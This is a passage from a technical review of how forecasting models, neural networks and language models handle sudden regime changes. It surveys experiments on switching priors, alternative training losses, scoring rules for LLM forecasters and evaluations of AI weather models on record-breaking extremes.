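Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, show that fixed share is equivalent to Bayesian updating with a switching rate of α. With α = 0, it becomes ordinary Bayesian averaging, which assumes that the same forecaster is always best. They also give a limit, valid for any data, on the extra log loss from choosing the wrong rate. Its formula is the same as the one for a wrong forecast of a break. If the best rate in hindsight is 1% and the user chose 0.1%, the limit is 0.014 nats per period. If the best rate is 0.1% and the user chose 1%, it is 0.007 nats. Log loss therefore gives some reason to choose a higher value when the hazard is uncertain.

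### Networks trained on hidden switches

If a developer trains a network on sequences with random switches, the predictor with the lowest expected log loss is the Bayesian one whose prior matches how often switches occur in those sequences. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, tested whether real networks come close to this predictor. Their results are the main evidence against the claim that minimising an average loss teaches a model to ignore breaks.

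They generated sequences of 256 coin flips. In each one, the coin's chance of heads could change suddenly, and nothing marked the change. They trained five kinds of network, including a transformer (the design behind most language models) and several older networks that read one value at a time. The loss was log loss on the next flip. They used four rules for placing the switches:

- Switches came at regular intervals.
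- The lengths of the segments between switches were random, with every length from 1 to 256 equally likely.
- A switch came halfway through the sequence with probability 1/2. If it did, each half had a switch at its own midpoint with probability 1/2, and so on. This gives an average of four switches, although half of the sequences have none.
- A switch became less likely as a segment grew longer, with a probability of 1/(2n) after n flips.

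Exact Bayesian algorithms already existed for the halving rule (PTW) and the 1/(2n) rule (LIN). Genewein and colleagues also compared the networks with a KT estimator that was given the location of each switch and restarted its counts there. They trained each kind of network from ten random starting points and tested it on 10,000 new sequences. They measured total excess log loss relative to a predictor that was always given the coin's true chance of heads.

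The best network of each kind came close to the optimal algorithm, though the simplest design did slightly worse on the halving rule. On the 1/(2n) rule, every network matched LIN almost exactly from every starting point. With regular switches, the networks learned the switch dates and did as well as the estimator that was given them. For segments of random length, the researchers had no exact algorithm to compare with, but the networks beat LIN.

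The networks also learned the pattern of switches in their training data. Those trained on the 1/(2n) rule performed much like LIN when the researchers tested them on segments of random length, while those trained on the halving rule did slightly better than PTW. The researchers also tested networks on sequences of 512 flips, where the halving rule makes a switch most likely at flip 256. The networks had trained only on sequences of 256 flips, and they underestimated the probability of a switch at that point. Most therefore did better than the optimal algorithm when no switch came and worse when one did. One network had its largest losses around flip 128, where a switch was most likely in its training data. Performance declined further on sequences of up to 4,096 flips.

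This is strong evidence that neither log loss nor the networks themselves prevent a model from learning about breaks, but much weaker evidence about recessions. The researchers could generate as many sequences as they liked, and the halving rule alone gave an average of four switches in every 256 flips, whereas economists have no comparable data.

*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to numerical forecasts. Its transformers were given 30 examples of a linear rule that changed once, between the 10th and the 20th example, and had to infer both rules from the examples. In tests with the change after the 12th example, a transformer that was not told the change point closely matched the Bayesian average over all possible change points. Before the change, its errors were larger than those of a transformer given the change point, because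 its forecasts already allowed for a possible change. At the change, its error rose sharply, and it needed several more examples to recover. A transformer told of the change one example after it happened recovered at once.

The delay here came from missing information, and supplying such information can help with real data too. Dudley and colleagues gave a pretrained model the dates of policy changes that affected infectious diseases in Thailand. This cut the error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before a change. However, even the version without dates had information on whether the policy should raise or lower cases, which forecasters often lack.

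A network's design also affects how well it can discount old data. *Learning to Adapt* (Qin, Jiang and Zhu, 2026) studies attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each earlier input counts. The paper shows that when the task drifts over time, a simplified form of attention has lower errors if it includes a "gate" that can learn to give recent inputs more weight.

### Networks trained without switches

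Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, ran the opposite experiment. They trained a small transformer on coins that landed heads either 20% or 80% of the time and never switched, then tested it on a coin that changed from 20% to 80% heads after 128 flips. A Bayesian predictor that rules out switches bases its forecast on the difference between the number of heads and tails. Tails lead by about 77 when the coin changes, and each later flip reduces the lead by an average of 0.6, so the predictor needs about 128 flips to reach even odds, as many as came before the change. A predictor that allows a 1% chance of a switch at each flip would assign about 90% probability to the change after roughly eight flips.

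The transformer adapted to the change nearly as slowly as the predictor that rules out switches. Right after the change, that predictor's excess log loss was about 1.2 bits per flip (a bit is 0.69 nats). After another 128 flips, it was still 0.57 bits, and the transformer's was 0.60. The transformer did better by up to 0.17 bits during part of the transition.

Feder and Urbanke found the same slow adaptation in a harder task, where each symbol came from a set of 64 and depended on the one before. They replaced the rules after 256 symbols. After another 768, the transformer's excess loss was still 0.42 bits per symbol, compared with 0.07 when the rules stayed the same.

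Together, these experiments suggest that a network learns the hazard in its training data, whether high, low or zero. A developer with too few real breaks can add simulated ones, but the model will then tend to learn the simulation's hazard. If simulated breaks are too common, the model will react to noise as if it were a new regime.

Feder and Urbanke expect language models to adapt to a change as slowly as a predictor that gives switches zero probability. But language models learn from text, and Genewein and colleagues point out that documents often change topic without marking the change. Pretraining may therefore teach a language model to predict as if switches were frequent. To test how language models update, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, showed eight open models a sequence of 100 coin flips in which the chance of heads fell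 from 75% to 25% after the 50th flip. They then fitted a formula in which each new flip multiplies the weight of all earlier flips by γ, so γ = 1 means no forgetting.

The fitted discount factors ranged from 0.31, a memory of less than two flips, to 0.91, a memory of about 11. Gupta and colleagues call the discount slight, but even with an 11-flip memory, forecasts will often shift when the coin hasn't changed, so if anything these models updated too fast.

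*BayesBench* (2026) tested language models on coins with a fixed probability of heads. After up to 100 flips, the smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' estimates frequently moved too far towards 0% or 100%. Language models can therefore update too much as well as too little, even on a simple coin.

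## Change the loss and hold the model fixed

Those experiments varied the training data. To measure what the loss contributes, researchers train the same model on the same data several times and change only the loss. A better score under the new loss does not prove that the old loss caused the model to miss breaks, because forecasts can become sharper without containing more information about when a break will come. Researchers therefore also need to check which errors the change removed.

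### A loss for sudden steps

Suppose a series stays at 0 for four days and then at 10 for four days. One forecast says 5 for all eight days. Another predicts the jump from 0 to 10 but places it two days late. Both have a total squared error of 200, although most users would find the late jump far more useful.

*Shape and Time Distortion Loss for Training Deep Time Series Forecasting Models* (Le Guen and Thome, 2019) introduces DILATE, a loss designed to tell such forecasts apart. It is a weighted sum of a shape term and a timing term. The shape term uses dynamic time warping, which matches each forecast value with one or more actual values, keeping them in order, so that the total squared difference is as small as possible. For the late step, every forecast 0 can be matched with an actual 0 and every forecast 10 with an actual 10, so the shape error is zero. No matching reduces the flat forecast's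 shape error, which is still 200. The timing term penalizes matches between different dates in proportion to the square of the gap, which still adds to the loss of the late step.

Ordinary dynamic time warping is hard to train on because a tiny change in the forecast can switch which matching is best. DILATE uses all possible matchings and gives the better ones much more weight, so its loss changes smoothly.

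Le Guen and Thome trained two small networks, one of them recurrent (reading one value at a time), on artificial steps, heartbeats and hourly road traffic in California. The table shows the recurrent network's average errors over ten runs, first when trained on squared error and then when trained on DILATE. Lower is better, and the units differ between cells.

| Data | Squared error | Shape error | Timing error |
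|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial steps | 1.10 → 1.21 | 24.6 → 23.1 | 17.2 → 14.8 |
| Heartbeats | 21.2 → 30.3 | 17.8 → 16.1 | 8.3 → 6.6 |
| Road traffic | 0.89 → 1.00 | 24.6 → 23.0 | 15.4 → 14.4 |

The other network also improved on shape and timing, but its squared error on the traffic data tripled, from 0.62 to 1.93. When this network was trained on the shape term alone, without the timing term, its timing error on the artificial steps was 26.9, compared with 15.3 under squared error, because it predicted sharp steps at the wrong times.

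A network should do better on the measures it was trained on, so Le Guen and Thome also used two measures that were not part of the loss. One measures how well a forecast reproduces steep rises and falls, and DILATE did clearly better on it for the artificial steps. The other uses a program to find sudden changes in the forecast and the real series, then measures how far apart in time they are. DILATE barely improved this timing. For the recurrent network, it reduced the distance from 2.87 to 2.70 time steps on the artificial data and by less than 0.1 on the other two datasets.

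The steps in the artificial data were also largely predictable from the input. Every example contained a step, preceded by two peaks in the input. The difference in the peaks' heights gave the size of the step, and the gap between them gave its date to within three time steps. A network trained on squared error can learn these relationships and still forecast a ramp, because the mean spreads the step over the possible dates. The experiment therefore tests how networks forecast predictable breaks.

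A follow-up, *Deep Time Series Forecasting with Shape and Temporal Criteria* (Le Guen and Thome, 2021), tested the same change of loss on two larger networks and found mixed effects. On temperature readings from an electricity transformer, a network called N-Beats reproduced steep changes much better with DILATE, and its squared error fell from 32.5 to 26.0. On electricity consumption, the loss made little difference. Because a sharp forecast with a single step on a single date hides the uncertainty about the date, the follow-up also adds a method that produces a small set of sharp forecasts with different shapes and dates, much like the sampled paths discussed earlier.

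### Copying the last value

Some networks seem to respond to every change one step late. Kosma, Nikolentzos and colleagues call this "mimicking" in *Time Series Forecasting Models Copy the Past* (2022), and say it occurs when forecasts are closer to the previous value than to the value they are meant to predict. They found it in all three types of network they trained, on all five real data sets. When one network forecast the next hour's air pollution in Beijing, the squared distance between its forecasts and the current hour's value was a fifth of the squared distance to the next hour's value.

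By this definition, however, even a perfect forecaster can mimic, so copying the last value is a fault only when the data allow a better forecast. If a series is equally likely to rise or fall by the same amount, the mean of the next value is the current value, so copying has the lowest expected squared error. Exchange rates behave much like this. On the exchange-rate data, repeating the last value had a lower squared error (0.248) than any of the three networks (0.270 to 3.811).

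Kosma and colleagues add a penalty to squared error to discourage copying. With their penalty, the loss for one date can be written as

(actual value − forecast)² × (1 + λ × (actual change)²)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is squared error with more weight on dates when the series moved a lot. Like counting each break several times, the extra weight changes which forecast scores best. In the earlier example of a series with a 5% chance of a jump each month, the best forecast for the next month under squared error was a rise of 2. With λ = 0.01, it is a rise of 5.4, and with λ = 1, it is 19.4, not far below the 21 of a month with a jump. The forecaster has learned nothing new about when the jump will come, but now predicts something close to a jump every month.

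The results fit this pattern. The penalty added an average of 3.3 percentage points, across all the models and data sets, to accuracy in predicting whether a series would rise or fall. On the electricity data, one network's accuracy rose from 28% to 44%, but its squared error became eight times as large. That was nearly six times the error from repeating the last value. The paper describes the average increase in squared error as slight, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

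### Newer losses for time series

Researchers have since proposed many other replacements for squared error. The survey *Deep Time-Series Forecasting in 10 Years* (2026) notes that squared error treats the values on different dates as unrelated, although neighbouring values usually move together. *CP Loss* (2026) describes over-smoothed forecasts as a well-documented result of such point-by-point losses. It instead compares forecasts and outcomes through a filter that the network learns during training. Other losses listed in *vLinear* (2026) compare the frequencies in the forecast and the outcome, or score the trend and the seasonal pattern separately.

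Kudrat, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Patch-wise Structural Loss for Time Series Forecasting*, tested one of these losses unusually widely. Their loss divides each forecast into short stretches and compares the average level, variation and direction of movement in each stretch with those of the actual series. They added it to squared error for five models and seven data sets, including weather, electricity use and exchange rates. Adding it improved the forecasts in 134 of 140 cases and reduced a simple linear model's squared error by an average of 5.2%.

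Training on a different loss can lower a model's squared error on new data, because a model trained on limited data rarely reaches the lowest squared error possible there, and extra terms in the loss can help it get closer. These results therefore suggest that squared error can be a poor loss to train on, but not that the forecast that minimizes it is wrong. Some of the gain may also come from tuning, because Kudrat and colleagues adjusted two settings of the new loss but kept the settings that each model's developers had chosen for squared error. *RI-Loss* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar gains on eight data sets with a loss that encourages a model's errors to look like random noise.

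In another test, Kudrat and colleagues trained models on readings from one electricity transformer and applied them, without retraining, to readings from another transformer or taken at a different interval. The new loss did better in 34 of 36 comparisons and in one case cut the squared error by a third, from 0.914 to 0.613. The test resembles a change of regime because the new series follows somewhat different rules, but the change had already happened by the time of each forecast, and the models had received a long stretch of the new series. The main tests averaged errors over the whole test period and did not separate out the times near a break.

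### How much of the flatness is a fault?

In *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that separates justified smoothing from excessive smoothing. They trained a small transformer to predict the next hour's return (the percentage change in price) for 1,000 US stocks from each stock's previous 96 hours. The loss was squared error, a loss that rewards only the correlation between forecasts and actual returns across the 1,000 stocks in each hour, or a mixture of the two.

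| Loss | Spread of forecasts ÷ spread of actual returns | Correlation with actual returns | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.027 | 0.046 | 0.0004 |
| Correlation | 25 | 0.124 | 0.42 |
| Mixture | 1.8 | 0.126 | 0.0014 |

With squared error as the loss, the forecasts were almost flat, varying only 2.7% as much as the actual returns. Most of this flatness was correct because, as explained earlier, forecasts with the lowest expected squared error vary in proportion to their correlation with the outcomes, and a correlation of 0.046 justifies a spread of only 4.6%. The forecasts were still about 1.7 times too flat, though this figure is approximate because both numbers are averages over many hours. The mixture's forecasts varied more than the returns themselves, even though their correlation of 0.126 justifies a spread of only 12.6%. Their squared error was over three times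 that of the forecasts trained with squared error.

When Wan and colleagues used the same model to predict changes in trading volume, which are much easier to forecast, the flattening largely disappeared. The spread was 39% with both squared error and the mixture. They found the same pattern in two pretrained models, TimesFM and Chronos, on 97 public forecasting tasks. On tasks where simple models could explain at least 30% of the variance, both kept about three quarters of the real spread. On the six tasks where simple models explained less than 5%, both kept less than 6% of it. TimesFM was trained on squared error and Chronos on log loss, so the predictability of a series seems to affect flatness more than the choice between these losses. Of the 15 foundation models in the paper's survey that disclose a forecasting loss, only four use squared error or something close to it.

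The stock experiment also gives the best evidence that changing the loss can affect what a model learns. The correlation loss raised the correlation from 0.046 to 0.124 with the same inputs and network. A perfect forecaster trained on squared error would have ranked the stocks just as well, so the actual model must have missed a usable signal. The signal is valuable, since a simple trading rule had a much better ratio of return to risk when it used forecasts from the correlation loss or the mixture.

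However, the correlation loss alone doesn't train a model to predict a market-wide crash. It compares stocks with each other within the same hour, so if every return were 5 points lower, the correlation would be the same.

### Storms in the wrong place

Suppose a storm raises the wind speed in one town by 20 metres per second, but the forecast put it in the next town. The squared error is 400 for missing the real storm plus 400 for predicting one that did not come, or 800. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. A forecast of no storm would have had an error of only 400. If the storm is equally likely to hit either town, forecasting it at full strength in one gives an expected squared error of 400, while forecasting a half-strength storm in both gives 200. This is why squared error favours the broad, weak storms described earlier.

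To remove this incentive, Subich and colleagues separate two kinds of error that squared error mixes together. They break each weather map into spherical harmonics, which are waves on a globe. Long waves describe large features such as high-pressure systems, and short waves describe small ones such as the core of a hurricane. For each wavelength, let a be the strength of the waves in the forecast, b their real strength and c the correlation between the two patterns. The squared error at that wavelength is

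(a − b)² + 2ab(1 − c)

The first part measures errors in strength, and the second measures errors in position. But a also appears in the second part, so a model that cannot place small features correctly can reduce its loss by making them weaker. The modified loss replaces ab with the larger of a² and b²:

(a − b)² + 2 max(a², b²)(1 − c)

At the earlier example's correlation of 0.6, squared error is lowest when the forecast's waves have 60% of their real strength. If the real strength is 1, the modified loss is 0.96 for those waves and 0.80 for waves of full strength, so the best forecast has waves of realistic strength. The modified loss still depends on the correlation, and falls as the forecast puts features closer to their real positions.

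Subich and colleagues also tracked smoothing during ordinary training, using a coarser version of GraphCast. The model quickly weakened waves about 400 km long, then slowly strengthened them again as it learned to predict them. Throughout, the waves' strength stayed close to their correlation with the real weather, as it should in theory under squared error.

They then fine-tuned a fully trained GraphCast, continuing its training with the modified loss. This took about 26 days on a single graphics processor, compared with roughly a year to train similar models from scratch. They used data from 2016 to 2021 and tested the result on 2022. In the original model's five-day forecasts, features smaller than about 1,250 km were noticeably too weak. The new model kept realistic detail down to about 160 km. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first is the scale at which the original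 model loses detail, while the second is the scale at which the new model starts to add too much.

The effect of the modified loss is clearest in forecasts of tropical cyclones. The original model made cyclones too weak, and increasingly so in longer forecasts. The new model made them about as strong as they are in the weather maps it trained on, where they are slightly too weak, but its errors in their position were no smaller. For Hurricane Ian in 2022, both models' five-day forecasts put the storm within about 125 km of its real position, but only the original made it unrealistically weak.

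Extra training alone might have improved the model, so Subich and colleagues repeated the same fine-tuning with ordinary squared error and with absolute error. Both versions still blurred small features, although the one trained with absolute error blurred medium-sized features somewhat less. This is evidence that the modified loss restored the detail, rather than the extra training.

The controls did much better on probabilistic forecasts. To get a range of forecasts from each model, the researchers combined nine forecasts for the same moment, each started 12 hours after the last, and scored them with CRPS. The table shows the results for five-day forecasts (lower is better).

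| Version | Pressure pattern (height at 500 hPa) | Temperature | Humidity | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.3 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 1.340 |
| Fine-tuned on squared error | 82.1 | 0.664 | 0.526 | 1.335 |
| Fine-tuned on absolute error | 80.6 | 0.654 | 0.499 | 1.313 |
| Fine-tuned on modified loss | 80.5 | 0.653 | 0.510 | 1.341 |

For forecasts of 2.5, 5 and 7.5 days, training with absolute error gave the best score in eight of the twelve comparisons, and training with the modified loss did in the other four. So a developer who mainly wants accurate probabilities could get much of the benefit from more training with a common loss, but one who needs a single realistic map has a much stronger reason to use the modified loss.

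The modified loss suits fields such as wind and pressure better than rain, which is patchy and never negative, and it made rain forecasts worse at short range. Subich and colleagues also say they have not shown that the new model behaves better in conditions outside its training data, which would include record-breaking weather.

### Five scoring rules for one language model

For language models, changing the loss means changing the reward. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events and tested it on another 965. The questions covered subjects such as politics, economics and sport, and were about events 7 to 90 days ahead. One was whether US consumer prices would be up at least 4% over the year.

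The model answered each training question eight times. Training then made the reasoning behind better-than-average forecasts more likely and the reasoning behind worse ones less likely. The researchers did this separately with five rewards, all proper scoring rules. They used the log score, the Brier score, the spherical score, which divides the probability p given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), and two rules from the "beta" family. Beta(2,8) is most sensitive to differences between low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to differences near 50%.

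All five rewards have the same best forecast, but they can rank two wrong forecasts differently. Suppose an event has a true chance of 5%, and the model's answers include 1% and 10%. On average, 1% gets the better Brier score, because it is 4 percentage points from the true chance and 10% is 5 points away. But 10% gets the better log score, because it is twice the true chance, while 1% is a fifth of it. Training on the Brier score may therefore move a model towards underestimating a rare event, and training on the log score may move it towards overestimating the event, until more training corrects the error.

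In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, with forecasts sorted into ten groups by probability. The last three columns show a statistical model's estimates of how much of each improvement in the Brier score came from changes in bias, noise and information, as a percentage of the untrained model's score. Bias means giving probabilities that are generally too high or too low. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcomes, and information is variation that tracks them.

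| Reward | Brier score | Log loss | Calibration error | From less bias | From less noise | From more information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.1861 | 0.559 | 0.110 | – | – | – |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 6.1% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 5.8% | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 6.4% | −0.4% | 2.2% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 6.6% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
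| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 3.7% | −1.6% | 3.7% |

For comparison, 28.5% of the test events happened, so always forecasting 28.5% would give a Brier score of 0.204. Training on any of the rewards improved the model and, except for Beta(8,8), the differences between rewards were much smaller than the gain from training. Beta(8,8) gives forecasts of 1% and 10% almost the same score, and the model trained on it was the worst calibrated of the five.

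For four of the five rewards, most of the improvement came from less bias. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one and were better calibrated, which suggests that the untrained model had overestimated the chance of most events. On these questions, then, the main fault was overestimating events, not giving sudden ones too little probability.

Turtel and colleagues trained the model only once with each reward for the main comparison, so luck could explain some of the differences. When they repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds each, the Brier reward's small lead disappeared. The average Brier score was 0.1651 with the log reward and 0.1662 with the Brier reward. The log-trained models were also better calibrated, with an average calibration error of 0.043 compared with 0.066. The Brier reward still produced more informative but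 noisier forecasts. It might suit someone who averages many forecasts from one model, since averaging can remove much of the noise, but the log reward might be better for someone who acts on a single forecast.

The study did not analyze breaks separately, and its averages would barely show a problem with them. Suppose 50 of the 965 questions had been about possible breaks with a true chance of 5%, and a model had said 1% for all of them. This error would have raised its expected Brier score by only 0.00008, about a sixth of the gap between the log and Brier rewards in the table, and that gap turned out to be luck. The researchers also limited all forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which caps the log score's penalty for ruling out an event that then happens.

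### Whether the gains come at breaks

If a loss taught models to ignore breaks, replacing it should help most on series that contain them. *Noise Titration* (2026) includes a small comparison in which a model called Fern was trained on either CRPS or log loss and then forecast several chaotic series. These included the Lorenz system, the two-loop system used to test PathFM, and a variant labelled "Lorenz-Switch". For forecasts of 192 steps, a simple bell-curve version of log loss gave about 2.3 times the squared error of CRPS on both series. For 64 steps, it gave 5.7 times the error on the ordinary system and only 1.9 times on the variant. Changing the loss made a large difference, but no larger on the switching series than on the ordinary one.

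A developer therefore has good reason to change the loss if forecasts are too blurred, if predicted changes have the wrong shape or somewhat wrong timing, or if a language model misuses low probabilities. The evidence that a new loss helps a model predict breaks is much weaker. The stock experiment shows that a new loss can uncover a signal missed in training with squared error, but nobody in these studies found such a signal before a break. A direct test would train identical models on different losses, hold out a set of real breaks, and compare the probabilities the models gave just before those breaks with those they gave in calm periods.

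## Score rare breaks without rewarding false alarms

A fair test of whether a forecaster misses breaks has to include calm periods. After a crisis, people usually compare what forecasters said just before it, which favours anyone who predicts a crisis every year.

### The forecaster's dilemma

The economy in the earlier example has a 10% chance each year of shrinking by 4% and a 90% chance of growing by 2%. One forecaster always gives a recession its true probability of 10%, another always says 2%, and an alarmist always says 90%. The table shows their expected CRPS (lower is better).

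| Stated chance of recession | Recession years only | All years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.76 | 0.58 |
| 10% (true) | 4.86 | 0.54 |
| 90% | 0.06 | 4.38 |

In recession years the alarmist looks almost perfect, but over all years its score is about eight times as bad as the honest forecaster's. *Forecaster's Dilemma* takes its title from this problem, which also affects single-number forecasts. In its simulation, outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster makes perfect use of the available information, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to each of that forecaster's predictions. Over all cases, the extremist's mean squared error is 6.96, compared with 0.67 for the first forecaster. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist has the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

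This happens because the weight depends on the outcome. Such a weight changes which forecast scores best, as counting each break several times in training does, and so makes a proper score improper. If only recessions count, the best forecast in the example is a 100% chance of recession. The distortion is smaller when outcomes are easy to predict. With a strong enough signal, the simulation ranks the forecasters correctly even when only extreme cases are scored.

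The same thing happens with real economic forecasts. *Forecaster's Dilemma* compares four models of US growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. For growth one quarter ahead, a model whose coefficients and volatility could drift over time scored better than a simpler model with fixed ones, with a CRPS of 0.292 against 0.330. In the weakest tenth of quarters, the simpler model scored slightly better, with 0.654 against 0.659, and its lead was larger for forecasts four quarters ahead, with 0.870 against 0.970. Strangely, when the inflation forecasts were scored only on quarters of high inflation, all four models seemed better at predicting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter.

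### Averages that hide rare events

Averaging over all cases avoids this trap, but rare events may hardly affect the result. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 50 questions that are coin flips and 50 about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster knows which rare events will happen but says 50% for every coin flip. Its average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.125. Another says 5% for every rare event but improves its score on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15. Its average is about 0.1, so it ranks higher even though it can't tell which rare events will happen.

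The second forecaster is quite skilful, since a calibrated forecaster would have to say about 82% or 18% each time to score 0.15 on coin flips. But even saying 72% or 28% on the coin flips would improve the average as much as perfect foresight about the rare events, because always saying 5% already gives a Brier score of only 0.0475 on those events. Under log loss, the averages are much closer, at 0.347 for the forecaster with perfect foresight and 0.338 for the other, but the second forecaster still scores better. A better solution is to report scores on the rare questions separately, choosing those questions by how likely the events seemed beforehand.

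Calibration alone can also mislead. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster looks worse calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts comes true, but is more useful and has a better Brier score (0.0085 compared with 0.0099). Similarly, a model that gives a recession the same probability every month can be well calibrated without ever giving warning of one.

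### Threshold-weighted scores

The threshold-weighted CRPS concentrates on extreme outcomes without ignoring false alarms. It gives each threshold t in the ordinary CRPS a weight w(t):

∫ w(t) (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt

To study recessions, a developer can set the weight to 1 for growth below zero and to 0 for everything else. In the example, the honest forecaster scores 4 × 0.9² = 3.24 if a recession comes and 4 × 0.1² = 0.04 if it doesn't. Its expected score is 0.36, compared with 0.39 for the forecaster that gives a recession a 2% chance and 2.92 for the alarmist. Expecting normal growth of 3% instead of 2% would not change any of these scores, because growth above zero has a weight of 0.

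The score is still proper because the weight depends on the threshold, which the developer fixes in advance, not on the outcome. In the study of US growth, the more flexible model again did better on this score for forecasts one quarter ahead, by 0.052 to 0.062.

The weighted score works badly when the data contain very few extreme events. In the example, the chance of no recession in ten years is 35%. If none occurs, the forecaster that says 2% would score 0.0016 a year and the honest one 0.04, so the wrong forecaster would win. *Forecaster's Dilemma* found the same problem in simulated samples of 100 outcomes. As the threshold rose, tests based on the weighted score increasingly favoured a forecast that gave extremes too little probability.

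The paper also found that ordinary log loss often distinguishes good forecasts from bad ones at least as well. But log loss still depends on observing breaks, and in the example it would take about 36 years of data to favour a 10% forecast over a 2% forecast by odds of 20 to 1.

### Can AI models forecast record-breaking weather?

Weather data contain far more extreme events than economic data, but researchers still disagree about how well AI models forecast weather extremes. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested models on weather more extreme than the models' training data. For each point on a global grid and each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed from 1979 to 2017. They then collected every case in 2018 or 2020 that broke one of these records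 over land, excluding Antarctica. For 2020 this gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can break records at many grid points, so these records are not separate events.

They compared GraphCast and two other AI models, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, a physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts that calculates the weather from equations for the motion of the atmosphere. Over all cases in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models predicted wind better. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost all lead times.

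The AI models also predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme the record values would be. These underestimates grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data.

To check for the forecaster's dilemma, they selected cases in which the forecast, rather than the outcome, broke a record. HRES still did better than GraphCast. It also had a better trade-off between missed records and false alarms.

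### The same information can score differently

A small calculation shows how squared-error training could produce much of this pattern. Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Forecast A varies as much as the outcomes and has a correlation of 0.8 with them. Forecast B contains the same information as forecast A but is multiplied by 0.8, which minimises the squared error.

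Over all cases, B therefore has the lower squared error. But when the outcome is 3, A predicts 2.4 on average and B predicts 1.9, and their squared errors are 0.72 and 1.40. B's average shortfall grows in proportion to the outcome, from 0.72 for an outcome of 2 to 1.08 for an outcome of 3. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Beyond the record* that even an ideal forecast of the mean would underestimate record-breaking outcomes by increasing amounts, so this pattern alone doesn't show that an AI model has a cap.

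In June 2026, Biegert, Allen and colleagues introduced a score intended to measure only the information in a forecast (*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*). For each model, they used the outcomes that followed low and high forecasts to turn every forecast into a probability distribution. Their method assumes only that a higher forecast means higher outcomes are more likely. They calculated the threshold-weighted CRPS of these distributions for 2020. On monthly records for temperature, wind, air pressure and rain, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable and lead time.

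This score measures potential skill, because the researchers fitted the distributions to the same outcomes they used for scoring. They also ran a stricter test with Pangu-Weather and HRES, fitting the distributions to data from 2018 and 2019 and scoring them on data from 2020. The ranking mostly stayed the same for the highest and lowest 1% of past values.

Zhang then worked with some of these critics on *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They gave HRES and three AI models the same starting conditions on 708 occasions in 2022 and scored them against the same weather maps. HRES generally had the lowest squared error on actual records, but it no longer consistently beat the AI models on the June score. On a threshold-weighted version of squared error, it was clearly the worst at longer lead times. The table shows how the models,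 including Microsoft's Aurora, predicted heat records, combining forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

| Model | Share of records missed | Share of predicted records that were false alarms | Predicted records ÷ actual records |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES caught more records partly because it predicted far more of them. A score that ignores false alarms therefore favours HRES, but the threshold-weighted squared error penalises a false alarm more than a comparable miss. For example, if the forecast is one degree below the record and the temperature is one degree above it, the loss is 1, but if the two are swapped, the loss is 3.

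Biegert and colleagues also split this score into information and calibration. The models contained similar amounts of information about records, though Pangu-Weather contained somewhat less, and most of the differences in score came from calibration. HRES missed 62% of wind records, while the AI models missed between 90% and 96%. Overprediction does not explain this advantage, because HRES predicted about the right number of wind records.

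Which model is more useful depends on the cost of each error. For every 100 actual heat records, HRES gives 152 warnings and misses 47 records, while Aurora gives 38 warnings and misses 73. If every warning prompts protection that fully prevents the damage, using HRES costs less overall when an unprotected record costs more than about 4.3 times as much as the protection. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for temperature and wind extremes. HRES was more valuable than the European Centre's own AI model where protection was cheap relative to the losses, and less valuable where it was expensive.

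### Probabilistic AI models

A single forecast of the mean cannot show whether a model gives record-breaking weather too low a probability. Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic AI models to have similar trouble with records, because they learn from the same historical weather. Dumé (2026) reported in June, in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events*, that the team had begun testing this.

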